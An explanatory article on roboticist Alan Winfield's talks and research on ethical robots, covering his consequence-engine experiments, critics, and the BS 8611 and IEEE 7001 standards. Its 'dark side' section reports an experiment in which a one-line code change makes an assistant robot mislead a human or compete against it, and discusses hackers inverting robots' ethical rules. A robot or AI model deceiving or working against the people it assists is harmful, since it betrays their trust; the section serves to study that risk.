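# Alan Winfield's public talks on ethical robots and machine ethics

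## What does Alan Winfield talk about, and how have his views changed?

Alan Winfield is a British engineer and professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. According to his UWE staff biography, *Alan Winfield*, he earned a doctorate in digital communications at the University of Hull in 1984, co-founded and led the company APD Communications, then moved to UWE in 1992 and co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He has built small robots that intervene to keep others out of danger and helped write technical standards on ethics and transparency. He has given public talks on both for more than a decade.

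### Ethics for people and ethics for robots

Most of Winfield's lectures rest on a distinction between robot ethics and machine ethics. Robot ethics, as he uses the term, is ethics for the people who design, sell and use robots. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that follow ethical rules themselves. For example, whether a toy company should let its talking doll record a child is a question of robot ethics. Trying to build a doll that could decide for itself when to keep a child's secret would be machine ethics.

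In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) calls robot ethics and machine ethics "two sides of the same coin". He considers robot ethics more pressing because companies are already rapidly developing driverless cars, assisted-living robots and smart toys. Robot ethics also has a large community that is making progress on standards and policy. Machine ethics remains basic research by a handful of scholars, and he knows of no ethical robot in real-world use. In *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues could count only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings.

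Other writers do not always use these terms the same way. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor defends "robot ethics" as a field of research, but he uses the term for the project of teaching robots right from wrong, which Winfield calls machine ethics.

### How ethical can a machine be?

It is from Moor that Winfield takes his scale for judging machines. Moor set out four kinds of ethical agent in a 2006 paper, and Winfield has explained them in talks and posts ever since his first lectures on the subject, usually with cutlery:

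- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Winfield's examples are kitchen knives and hammers. A blade can serve a surgeon or a murderer.
- An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have shaped it to avoid bad outcomes. The blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food is one, and so is a robot that stops when someone walks in front of it.
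- An *explicit ethical agent* can reason about ethics. Very few exist, because they are hard to build.
- A *full ethical agent* can make moral judgements and justify them. The only ones Winfield knows of are adult humans of sound mind.

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, November 2015), Winfield described a small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger step to explicit ones, and then a "huge gulf" before full ethical agents. He said these would almost certainly need something close to human-equivalent intelligence. Winfield, Michael and colleagues later added that full agency on Moor's definition requires consciousness, intentionality and free will.

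Winfield places his own robot among the explicit agents. It simulates the consequences of each possible action, compares the predicted harm, and applies a rule to choose between them. He thinks it fair to call that reasoning about ethics, but he adds that the robot cannot choose whether to follow its rule or explain afterwards why it acted as it did. "We call it an ethical zombie," he told the World Economic Forum, as Hutt reports in *How to build an ethical robot*. He meant that the robot behaves ethically only because somebody programmed it to. The word comes from philosophy of mind, where a zombie is an imagined being that acts just like a person but has no inner life.

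Winfield asked a moral philosopher, Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the first paper on the robots, whether they deserve to be called "ethical". She gave a guarded yes. Any plausible moral theory has to pay some attention to consequences, she argued, so a robot that weighs consequences can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", though nobody should say that it can choose the right action all things considered. Other critics say that such robots merely have a wider range of safe behaviour, and that "safety plus" would be a better name. Winfield and colleagues reply that intention makes an act ethical. They concede that robots have no intentions of their own, but argue that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers.

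The reply proves too much, because the designer of the blunt airline knife also had good intentions and nobody considers the knife a moral reasoner. If there is a real line between implicit and explicit agents, it must lie in the robot's mechanism, which predicts outcomes and applies a rule to them while the robot runs. Winfield and his co-authors describe explicit agents this way elsewhere in the same paper, and they admit that both the line and the list of machines that cross it remain controversial.

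### Top-down and bottom-up

Winfield's 2025 Cranfield notes include a second classification, which covers the ways a builder can get ethics into a machine. Its terms come from *Artificial morality* (2005), a paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach on strategies for making computers into moral reasoners. According to the notes, *Artificial morality* calls training a machine "top down", constraining it with rules "bottom up", and combining the two "hybrid". The notes have the first two terms reversed, since the paper uses "top down" for rules and "bottom up" for training.

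Wallach himself explains the terms the opposite way. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, published in Philosophy Now, he gives utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative and "even Asimov's laws for robots" as examples of top-down theories, which a programmer might turn into a procedure for checking whether an action is right. Wallach (2007) describes bottom-up approaches as inspired by evolution, developmental psychology and theories of learning. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* understands the terms the same way as Wallach, taking top-down to mean programming ethical theories directly into robots and bottom-up to mean artificial evolution or machine learning.

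Winfield reverses the usual meanings of "top-down" and "bottom-up". This was not a slip in one set of slides, since *Machine Ethics* has the same reversal in 2019. He calls his own robots bottom-up, but they carry a hard-coded rule that he compares to Asimov's first law (a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm), which makes them a textbook case of the top-down approach. GenEth, a system by Susan and Michael Anderson that he calls top-down because it relies on training, belongs nearer the bottom-up end. The reversal doesn't affect what he says about the machines themselves, but anyone moving from his talks to the wider literature will need to swap the two terms.

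### From "impossible" to "probably shouldn't"

Throughout his talks, Winfield asks whether anyone can build an ethical robot and whether anyone should. He changed his answer to the first question once, early on, and has kept the new answer since. His answer to the second has changed more, but more slowly.

He began as a sceptic on both. In a trade journal editorial, *Robot ethics and bad workmen*, Loughlin (2011) agreed with him that nobody would be able to implement Asimov's laws "for the foreseeable future". In his introductory book on robotics, written at about that time, Winfield said flatly that robots cannot be ethical. At that point he wanted roboticists to be ethical instead.

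His first lecture arguing otherwise opened the second day of an October 2013 conference on the social and ethical aspects of cognitive systems, held by EUCog, a European research network. EUCog's *Ethical robotics* has the video and his references, and his slides and a written summary also survive. In the summary, Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he says he has "completely changed" his mind about the claim in his book. He describes "a slow conversion from sceptic to believer" and credits Michael Fisher, a long-term collaborator who kept arguing that the problem was worth serious thought.

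Winfield changed his mind through safety engineering. He had been thinking about robots that carry a simulation of themselves and their surroundings, so that they can test an action before taking it and rule out the dangerous ones. He then found it "surprisingly easy" to extend the design so that the robot also predicts what will happen to a person nearby. In 2025 he explained the change with the example of seeing someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. You step in partly because you are a good person, but also because you can predict where they are heading. A robot could make that prediction with a simulator, a tool roboticists already used routinely.

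He also concluded in 2013 that we should try to build such robots, because the benefits far outweighed the hazards. The hazard he had in mind was that people might feel a robot with some moral agency was owed rights or ought to carry responsibilities. The summary includes nothing about anyone tampering with the robot's ethics, the danger that later changed his mind.

Winfield has been inconsistent about when he changed his mind on whether ethical robots were possible. At Cranfield in 2025 he said, "Until 2014 I thought the idea impossible." The abstract for his 2015 talk *From Robot ethics to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) dates his disbelief to "three years ago", in 2012. The 2013 video and summary rule out the later date, since he was already urging people to build ethical robots by then. He was probably remembering the experiments, since he, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published their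 first paper on a working ethical robot in 2014.

He grew more confident once he had results to show. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, the slides for a robotics workshop in Vienna in March 2015, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) end with the heading "A moral imperative" and ask why anyone would build amoral systems, given the choice. His view of ethical robots was never more favourable. That June, he gave the talk with the 2015 abstract at the Science Museum in London, about his move from robot ethics to ethical robots. There is a 14-minute recording of the talk and a 20-minute panel discussion, *Robot Ethics* (Winfield, Prescott and Richardson, 2015).

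Winfield gave a five-minute talk with 15 slides at the World Economic Forum in 2016, in a session on building intelligent machines. The video and slides are online. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield (2016) wrote afterwards that the biggest lesson, which surprised him, was that "robots don't need to be sentient to be ethical", so nobody has to wait for a breakthrough in AI. He also asked the audience whether, if we can build even minimally ethical robots, we are morally compelled to do so.

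"The Thinking Robot" is harder to date, because Winfield has used the title for years. The fullest version is Winfield's *The Thinking Robot*, an hour-long lecture with questions, whose transcript gives no venue or date. It most likely dates from the first half of 2016, because Winfield tells a questioner that he is "just writing right now" a paper with the working title "The Dark Side of Ethical Robots", and Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) was released on 8 June 2016. He also gave talks called "The Thinking Robot" in Bath in April 2018, at Dulwich Picture Gallery's *Contextual Lecture* that October, and in Glasgow in February 2019. IET's *The Thinking Robot* summarises the Bath talk, and the Royal Philosophical Society of Glasgow's *The thinking robot* (2019) gives the abstract of the Glasgow one. INCF's *The Thinking Robot* has an undated 53-minute recording.

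Only part of the 2016 lecture is about ethics. Most of it covers kinds of intelligence and what a robot gains from being able to ask "what if?" before it acts. But in the question session, Winfield already has doubts about ethical robots. He tells the audience that changing one line of code is enough to turn a co-operative robot into a competitive or even an aggressive one. He argues that it should be illegal to recode an ethical robot as an unethical one, and perhaps to make unethical robots at all. He said this about two years before he drew the conclusion that people now associate with this weakness.

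In June 2017 the Royal Institution in London released a discussion between Winfield and the French roboticist Raja Chatila on whether we can teach robots to make moral judgements. Explore AI Ethics' *Machine Morality* (2017) lists two recordings, a 35-minute talk and a 47-minute question session.

By early 2018, Winfield had begun to doubt whether ethical robots were a good idea. In February, the week Dieter Vanderelst presented their paper at a conference in New Orleans, Winfield published a blog post titled "Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all". He wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but added, "Now I'm not so sure." He worried that unscrupulous people could gain access to a robot's ethical rules and reverse them. Yet in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post for the York Festival of Ideas in June, Winfield (2018)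 still presented the ethical robots with some pride, as possible "first small steps toward thinking machines".

Winfield's retreat was narrower than the title of the post suggests. He doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into real-world, safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. He still thought designers must try to prevent ethical harm, and said in a footnote that "we absolutely must" design all robots to minimise it. In Moor's terms, he was giving up on explicit ethical agents, at least where lives depend on them, and keeping implicit ones as the goal. The following year, *Machine Ethics*, which he co-wrote, said that "ethical autonomous systems are needed". This need not mean he had returned to his 2015 view, because the paper counts implicit agents as ethical systems too, and recommends them for robots and AIs in the real world.

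By 2025 Winfield was expressing his doubt in the title of a talk, "How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't". He gave it on 5 June as the keynote of a workshop at Cranfield University called Machines with Morals, and put slides and notes on his blog in July. Near the start he showed the question he had ended on in Vienna ten years before, whether we have a moral imperative to try to build ethical robots. He credited it to Wallach and Allen, along with their answer, a qualified yes. He had quoted them in support in Vienna, but at Cranfield he went on to disagree with them. He has not disowned his research, and told the Cranfield audience that to the best of his knowledge it was the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot.

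His other recent appearances are about robot ethics. He spoke to the Swindon Science Cafe on "AI and why we should all be worried", and posted his slides and notes on 26 June 2025. They cover the energy and water that AI consumes, the badly paid people who label its data and moderate content, and the accidents and crimes in which it has played a part. He spends only a few lines dismissing the idea that AI itself is an existential threat. In March 2026 he was the guest on a podcast, *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026), which is available on Robohub. The episode is about new standards for ethics and transparency, which are rules for the people who make robots, although its title refers to ethical robot behaviour.

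## How do his ethical robots work, and why did he come to doubt them?

Winfield's ethical robots depend on a simulator he calls a consequence engine. Before the robot acts, the simulator predicts how each possible next action would affect the robot and anyone nearby. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) sets out the design and reports the first trials. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. Without the engine, the robot would still drive around and avoid obstacles, but it could not compare the possible outcomes of its actions.

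### How the engine chooses an action

The engine repeats the same cycle every half-second:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and the person.
2. The simulator plays out one possible action by the robot, together with the person's predicted movement. It contains a model of the world, models of the robot and the person, and an exact copy of the robot's controller.
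3. An evaluator scores the predicted danger to each of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4.
4. Once the simulator has been through every action, the engine applies an ethical rule to the scores.
5. The engine passes the result to the controller, which carries out the chosen action.

Suppose that a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and the robot has four possible actions. Winfield and colleagues score them like this:

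| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Only the person ends up in the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both end up in the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They bump into each other, and neither falls in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the person ends up in the hole |

A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. The ethical rule is an IF/ELSE statement. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot moves ahead and to the right. This causes a collision that the robot could have avoided, but it keeps the person out of the hole.

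The rule is cruder than most people's ethics. If the human's scores differ at all, the robot's own score has no effect on the choice, so the robot would drive into the hole to spare someone a slight bump. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) acknowledged a similar problem with their version of the engine, which gave them no way to specify that a robot may come too close to a person if that saves the robot from destruction.

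At Cranfield, Winfield also described the winning action as the one with the lowest combined score. Ahead right wins under that rule too, with 8 against 10, 20 and 10 for the other actions. But the two rules would give different results if a fifth action destroyed the robot and left the human perfectly safe (10 and 0). Under the 2014 rule the robot would choose that action, while under the combined-score rule it would still choose the collision. Anyone choosing between the rules has to decide how much damage to a robot is acceptable to spare a person a minor injury.

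The simulator's speed limits how many actions the engine can consider. The team used an open-source simulator called Stage, which ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second cycle. They looked 10 seconds ahead for each action, so they could test about 30 actions per cycle.

The real trials did not use the table. The team laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and treated each point as a place the robot could go. Nobody could score these 30 actions by hand, so the team used formulas. One formula favoured points near the goal. A second, stronger formula applied only when the simulator predicted danger for another robot, and favoured points near that robot. The table and the IF/ELSE rule that Winfield shows in his talks are a simplified version of what ran on the robots.

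The idea of checking a robot's actions before it takes them predates Winfield's work. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues credit the American roboticist Ronald Arkin with the earliest practical "ethical governor", which he designed for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain that the governor intercepted any proposed use of lethal force and vetoed it if it broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. If the attack passed, the governor looked for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage while still being likely to hit the target. Arkin tested it only in simulation, and assumed that the weapon could already identify its targets accurately. Winfield's engine can serve as a governor, but it can also come up with an action of its own, such as having the robot leave its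 route to rescue someone.

### Rescues and dithering

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a "hole" 60 centimetres square that existed only in software. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine and information about the hole. Robot H, which stood in for a human, had neither, so it drove straight on unless something got in its way.

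In the first trial, A had to reach a goal on the far side of the hole alone. It got round safely every time. In the second, H headed for the hole while A was on its way to the goal. When the engine predicted that H would fall in, A left its route, cut across H's path, and then carried on to its goal. It saved H in every run. A did not have to hit H, because H's own obstacle avoidance made it swerve away, which a pedestrian looking at a phone might not do as reliably.

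Winfield (2014) wrote in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the paper needed something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So the team added a second proxy human, H2, and sent both proxies towards the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved neither proxy in 14, one in 16 and both in 3.

A had time to save at least one of them, but it often failed because it would set off towards one robot and then turn towards the other. This happened because the engine starts afresh every half-second, with no memory of its last choice. When A did save one, it was largely by luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and sometimes the engine happened to detect one danger first.

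The team had given A no rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. That is a good reason for not deciding whom to save, but it does not justify the dithering. A could have picked one at random and stuck to that choice, which would have treated H and H2 equally and probably saved more of them. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that a robot in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* does this when it faces two equally bad options.

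A also had a lot of help in the trials. At Cranfield, Winfield said the simulator needs to run inside the robot, but in 2014 it ran on a laptop connected by wifi because the e-puck's computer was not powerful enough. A got the position of everything from an external tracking system. The team had programmed the arena into the simulator in advance, so A could not have responded to any change in its surroundings. The engine also simulated H as continuing in a straight line at the same speed, although its frequent updates corrected for small errors.

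The team claimed only a proof of principle, and these shortcuts are reasonable for one, but they avoid what may be the hardest part of the problem. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to recognise that a person is at risk, and from what. The risk can depend on whether an elderly person is frail, or whether a nurse is in the room.

### Humanoids and formal proofs

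Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. They wanted one NAO to follow Asimov's three laws in order of priority: protect humans, obey them, and protect itself. In four experiments, this NAO avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders, walked there when the proxy human told it to, approached danger to block the proxy human's path, and delayed obeying an order until it had blocked the path. The proxy human walked at less than half this NAO's speed, which made it easier to intercept.

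This version compared only a few actions, about once a second. It imposed an action only if that action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, a margin that Vanderelst and Winfield added to prevent needless switching. The margin might have reduced the e-puck's dithering, but it would not have solved the dilemma, because if two rescues scored the same, the robot would start neither.

Dennis and colleagues tried to prove that the engine chooses correctly. They used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program. The physical world has too many possible states for that, so they rebuilt the engine in Java and tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that if the robot had a safe path to a human in danger, that human never fell in. But they could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole was sometimes in the robot's way. One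 of the two humans fell in about 72% of the time.

They also tested the engine on its own, with every combination of four possible outcomes for four actions. They proved that it would choose an action that left a human in the hole only if every other action would too. The proof is strong evidence that the engine's logic is right, but not that a simulator's predictions are accurate. It also doesn't apply directly to the program on the e-pucks, which added up weighted scores instead of following a strict order of priorities. Researchers are still working on formal methods for ethical machines. In December 2026, Robohub published a report on a University of Manchester tutorial called Formal Ethical Agents and Robots.

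### Safety or ethics?

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey makes a fuller case for the "safety plus" objection to calling the robots ethical. She compares a robot that keeps another out of a hole to an autopilot that lands a plane smoothly. She thinks moral competence matters where the right answer is unclear and depends on understanding a social situation, such as when a robot looking after children has to decide whether to stop them doing something. Winfield's robots can handle one kind of danger in one setting. She suggests they may be implicit ethical agents in Moor's terms, closer to a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money than to a machine that reasons about ethics.

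Sharkey is right about how narrow the robots are, but the line she draws between safety and ethics is less convincing. Robot A does more than avoid an accident, because it gives up some of its own safety for another robot's, and its designers had to decide how much. In the third trial it also faced a question with no agreed answer, and could not deal with it.

In *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2016) object for a different reason. They say an ethical decision must be part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. As Sharkey explains their argument, the machine must be able to sense the world, judge how acceptable a situation is, and reprogram itself to do better next time. Winfield's robot keeps no record of its decisions and cannot learn from them, so Miller and colleagues conclude that it was misleading to suggest the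 robot was making ethical decisions.

Their standard seems too strict for judging a single act. A person who could not form new memories might still pull a child away from a hole, and most people would call that a good deed. The standard makes more sense as a test of whether to trust an agent in new situations. But a robot that met it would need to be able to rewrite its own ethical rules, which would make them harder to protect from tampering.

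The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. Sharkey warns that calling machines ethical may make it easier to forget that humans are responsible for what the machines do. She cites the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who is concerned that robots that appear to have moral agency are ending up in situations that raise real ethical questions. Winfield has at times been careless with his wording. He wrote that the dithering robot "changes its mind", and when a reader objected that it had no mind to change, he admitted to "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence".

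He has also conceded much of the larger point. In a piece Robohub published in 2015, he answered his own question, "how ethical is your ethical robot?", with "not very". Like Reilly-Cooper, he credits the robot with only a limited, consequentialist kind of ethics. He chose consequentialism partly because a simulator can estimate consequences, while he found it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

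Dennis and Fisher point out that a simulator can predict a fall but not a threat to someone's free will, and that it would have trouble with privacy inside a family. They give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might check that he knows the risks, but should then leave him alone. A robot that only minimised physical harm would try to stop him.

### The dark side

Winfield worried more about how easily someone could turn the robots against people than about whether they deserved to be called ethical. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player has to guess which. The player's robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups. Walter points to the right cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one.

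They acted this out with two NAOs and two positions on the floor that served as buttons. One NAO was the proxy human, which did not know which button was correct, and the other was the assistant, which did. The assistant had five possible actions: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the human would always go where it pointed.

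It then scored each robot's predicted position with this formula, which the 2016 version of the paper gives in full:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. If the human ends up on the wrong button, d is 0 and the score is about 0.08. If the human ends up on the correct button, and that button is a metre away from the wrong one, d is 1 and the score is almost exactly 1.

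The assistant picks the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2. What it does therefore depends on whose score it uses. A helpful robot uses the human's score. An aggressive robot uses the same score with a minus sign in front. With the buttons a metre apart, two of the assistant's possible actions in each situation are enough to show the difference:

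| Human is heading for | Assistant's action | Helpful robot's score | Aggressive robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Do nothing | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Wrong button | Point to correct button | 1 | −1 |
| Correct button | Do nothing | 1 | −1 |
| Correct button | Point to wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The helpful robot corrects a human who is going the wrong way and leaves the others alone. The aggressive robot lets a mistaken human carry on, because −0.08 is higher than −1, and misleads one who was going the right way. A robot that uses its own score instead of the human's becomes competitive. It heads for the correct button whatever the human is doing, and sometimes blocks the human's path. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only one line of code between the three versions, and all three behaved as expected in the laboratory.

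They say this is "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same abilities to help people as to harm them. In the 2018 version of the paper, they identify three risks:

- **Dishonest makers.** A company could build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests. No technical fix would prevent this, but the fear of exposure might, and ethical standards could help.
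- **Adjustable settings.** An owner or technician could change a robot's ethics, by accident or on purpose. The best protection is to have no such settings.
- **Hacking.** An attacker could rewrite the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. Makers could encrypt the rules, or have each robot check them with a secure server and switch its ethics off if the check failed. But a determined attacker might steal the keys.

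They consider hacking the most serious risk, and it is the main reason for the doubts about safety-critical robots that Winfield repeated in his 2018 blog post.

### Does the danger come from the ethics?

The experiment alone cannot justify Winfield's doubts about explicit ethics. In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield report the same three robots but still advocate ethical robots and call for laws to prevent their misuse. In 2018 they argued that ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" to hacking, because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. They agree that attackers can hack other robots too, but say those are much harder to turn into weapons. They did not test this argument, as the experiment included no attacks and no robot without ethical rules for comparison. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield introduces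 the claim with "we think".

The danger they demonstrated comes from combining good predictions about people with a score that someone can change. Many robots without explicit ethics could have both. To avoid pedestrians, a driverless car has to predict where they will go, and if its software penalizes collisions, an attacker could turn the penalty into a reward. An attacker who controlled the steering might not need to change any ethical rules. Easy inversion is therefore a reason to worry about any capable robot that predicts what people will do, not only ethical robots.

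Still, explicit ethics could make things worse in at least two ways. First, a robot might need to know more about people to help them than to do its ordinary job. Walter has to know what the player wants and whether the player will follow its advice, and a swindler could use that knowledge too. Second, Vanderelst and Winfield put the ethics in a separate layer that can overrule the rest of the robot. They recommended this in 2017 because it would let engineers inspect and verify the ethics independently, but it also gives an attacker one obvious target.

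Whether those extra risks outweigh the benefits depends on how many people ethical robots would protect, which the paper does not estimate. A car that sometimes prevented a death might be worth some added risk of hacking. The argument is stronger when a robot could be nearly as safe without explicit ethics, because adding them would bring little benefit.

Better security against tampering would still leave some broader risks, which Winfield and colleagues list in *Machine Ethics*, drawing on a paper by Stephen Cave and others. Ethical machines might fail, impose one set of values at the expense of others, or become beings to which people owe moral consideration. People might also get worse at making moral decisions because they leave them to machines.

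By 2018, Winfield and Sharkey were giving similar advice for different reasons. Sharkey wanted to keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding, because they lack it. Winfield wanted to keep explicit ethics out of robots on which lives depend, because someone might corrupt it. If robots came to understand people much better, that would weaken her objection and strengthen his.

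## What do the standards he helped to write require?

Whatever ethics a robot carries, Winfield holds people responsible for what it does. He helped to put that premise into words in September 2010, when two British research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group put five principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) reprinted them in *Principles of Robotics*. In short:

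1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
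5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group thought Asimov had addressed his laws to the wrong party, because any real law has to bind the humans who design and use robots. They found the fourth principle the hardest to word. They had no objection to a robot toy that gives comfort or seems intelligent, but they worried that once an owner was attached to it, the maker could claim it had needs and charge for meeting them. They therefore thought owners should always be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot really is.

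For the fifth principle, the group suggested a register like the one for cars. By 2015 Winfield was calling this idea "robot licence plates", according to Justin Richards's report of a talk Winfield gave to the Wiltshire branch of BCS, the British professional body for computing. A register would give an injured person somewhere to start, but it would not settle who was at fault. The group accepted that a designer and a user who had modified the robot might share the blame. In the commentary *EPSRC principles of robotics*, Boddington (2016) added that replacing human agency with a robot's may itself affect who counts as responsible, and that the principles might need to separate the ethics of design from the ethics of use.

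### BS 8611 and the teddy bear

The principles give designers aims, and BS 8611 adds a method called ethical risk assessment. Winfield co-drafted the standard, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in April 2016. The method extends ordinary safety assessment beyond physical injury. An *ethical harm* is anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An *ethical hazard* is a possible source of such harm, and an *ethical risk* is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four classes: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction and loss of employment.

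A trade article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), goes through the procedure clause by clause. The design team identifies the hazards and the people or animals they could affect, then estimates each risk. As a general rule, the robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same thing. The team tries to remove each hazard through design, adds safeguards where it can't, and checks the result by methods such as user validation, software verification and legal assessment. Robots that learn need extra care because two identical machines may start to behave differently. Their designers and operators should be able to identify the changes in each one.

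Winfield and Winkle (2020) worked through an example in *RoboTed*, about an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories, crawls about, and talks through a chatbot in the cloud. Parents can also use it as a child minder, watching and listening through it from elsewhere. Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards, including these:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Proposed change |
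|---|---|---|
| Child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Consider making the bear "sleep" to limit playtime |
| Child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Child can't tell when her parents are listening | High | Signal child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Parents rely too much on the child minder | High | Remove the function |
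| Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| No data to explain an accident | High | Build in a secure data logger |
| Faults cut the bear's life short | Medium | Use replaceable parts, especially the battery |

The exercise changed the imaginary product a good deal, and Winfield and Winkle even dropped one of its main functions. But their ratings cover only how likely each risk is, not how severe, so tripping over the bear and a battery fire are both rated medium. They did consider severity when they rejected the child minder, but the rating doesn't show it. Two of their remedies also conflict. To protect privacy, the maker should delete the child's data from the cloud as soon as it has used them, but the logger has to keep data in case of an accident. Their compromise is to store the log inside the bear and keep only the last few hours.

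Winfield and Winkle admit that the process is subjective and may miss risks. There are no agreed measures of over-trust, for example, so they want design teams to consult psychologists or social scientists and a wide range of users. They also had to add hazards missing from BS 8611, including weak security, even though hacking was Winfield's main worry about ethical robots.

BSI replaced the 2016 edition in March 2023, having gathered information on new types of robot and their hazards. It says it updated the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the clause on verification and validation (BSI, 2023). On its project page for the revision, BSI warns that the proposed mitigations "may not be sufficient for all scenarios".

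### IEEE 7001 and its levels

Winfield chaired the working group for IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the international engineering body IEEE. It is mostly meant to ensure that people can find out why a robot acted as it did, whereas the fourth principle is about whether they know that it is a machine. The standard also covers software such as chatbots and loan systems.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft in *IEEE P7001*. Different people need different information, so the group wrote separate requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each set runs from level 0, which means no transparency, up to a possible 5. To make transparency testable, the group phrased each level as a feature that is either demonstrably present or not. In simplified form, these are the draft levels for two of the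 groups, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
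| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the requirements of the levels below it, but for users, a designer can offer an interactive guide instead of a manual. The group deliberately set the higher levels beyond what most robots could do in 2021.

A company planning a new robot can use the levels to write a *specification*, which states how transparent the design has to be for each group. The paper's example is an imaginary firm designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It aims for level 3 for accident investigators, and justifies stopping there on the grounds that the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. An *assessment* is for a system that already exists, and states which levels it has reached and on what evidence. Winfield and colleagues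 assess the teddy bear, assuming that its maker has added the data logger:

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual that explains the risks, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it |
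| Accident investigators | 2 | The data logger |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

The bear gets a separate result for each of the five groups and no overall mark. Buyers need to see all five results, because a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. For the same reason, Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a product "compliant" would be misleading.

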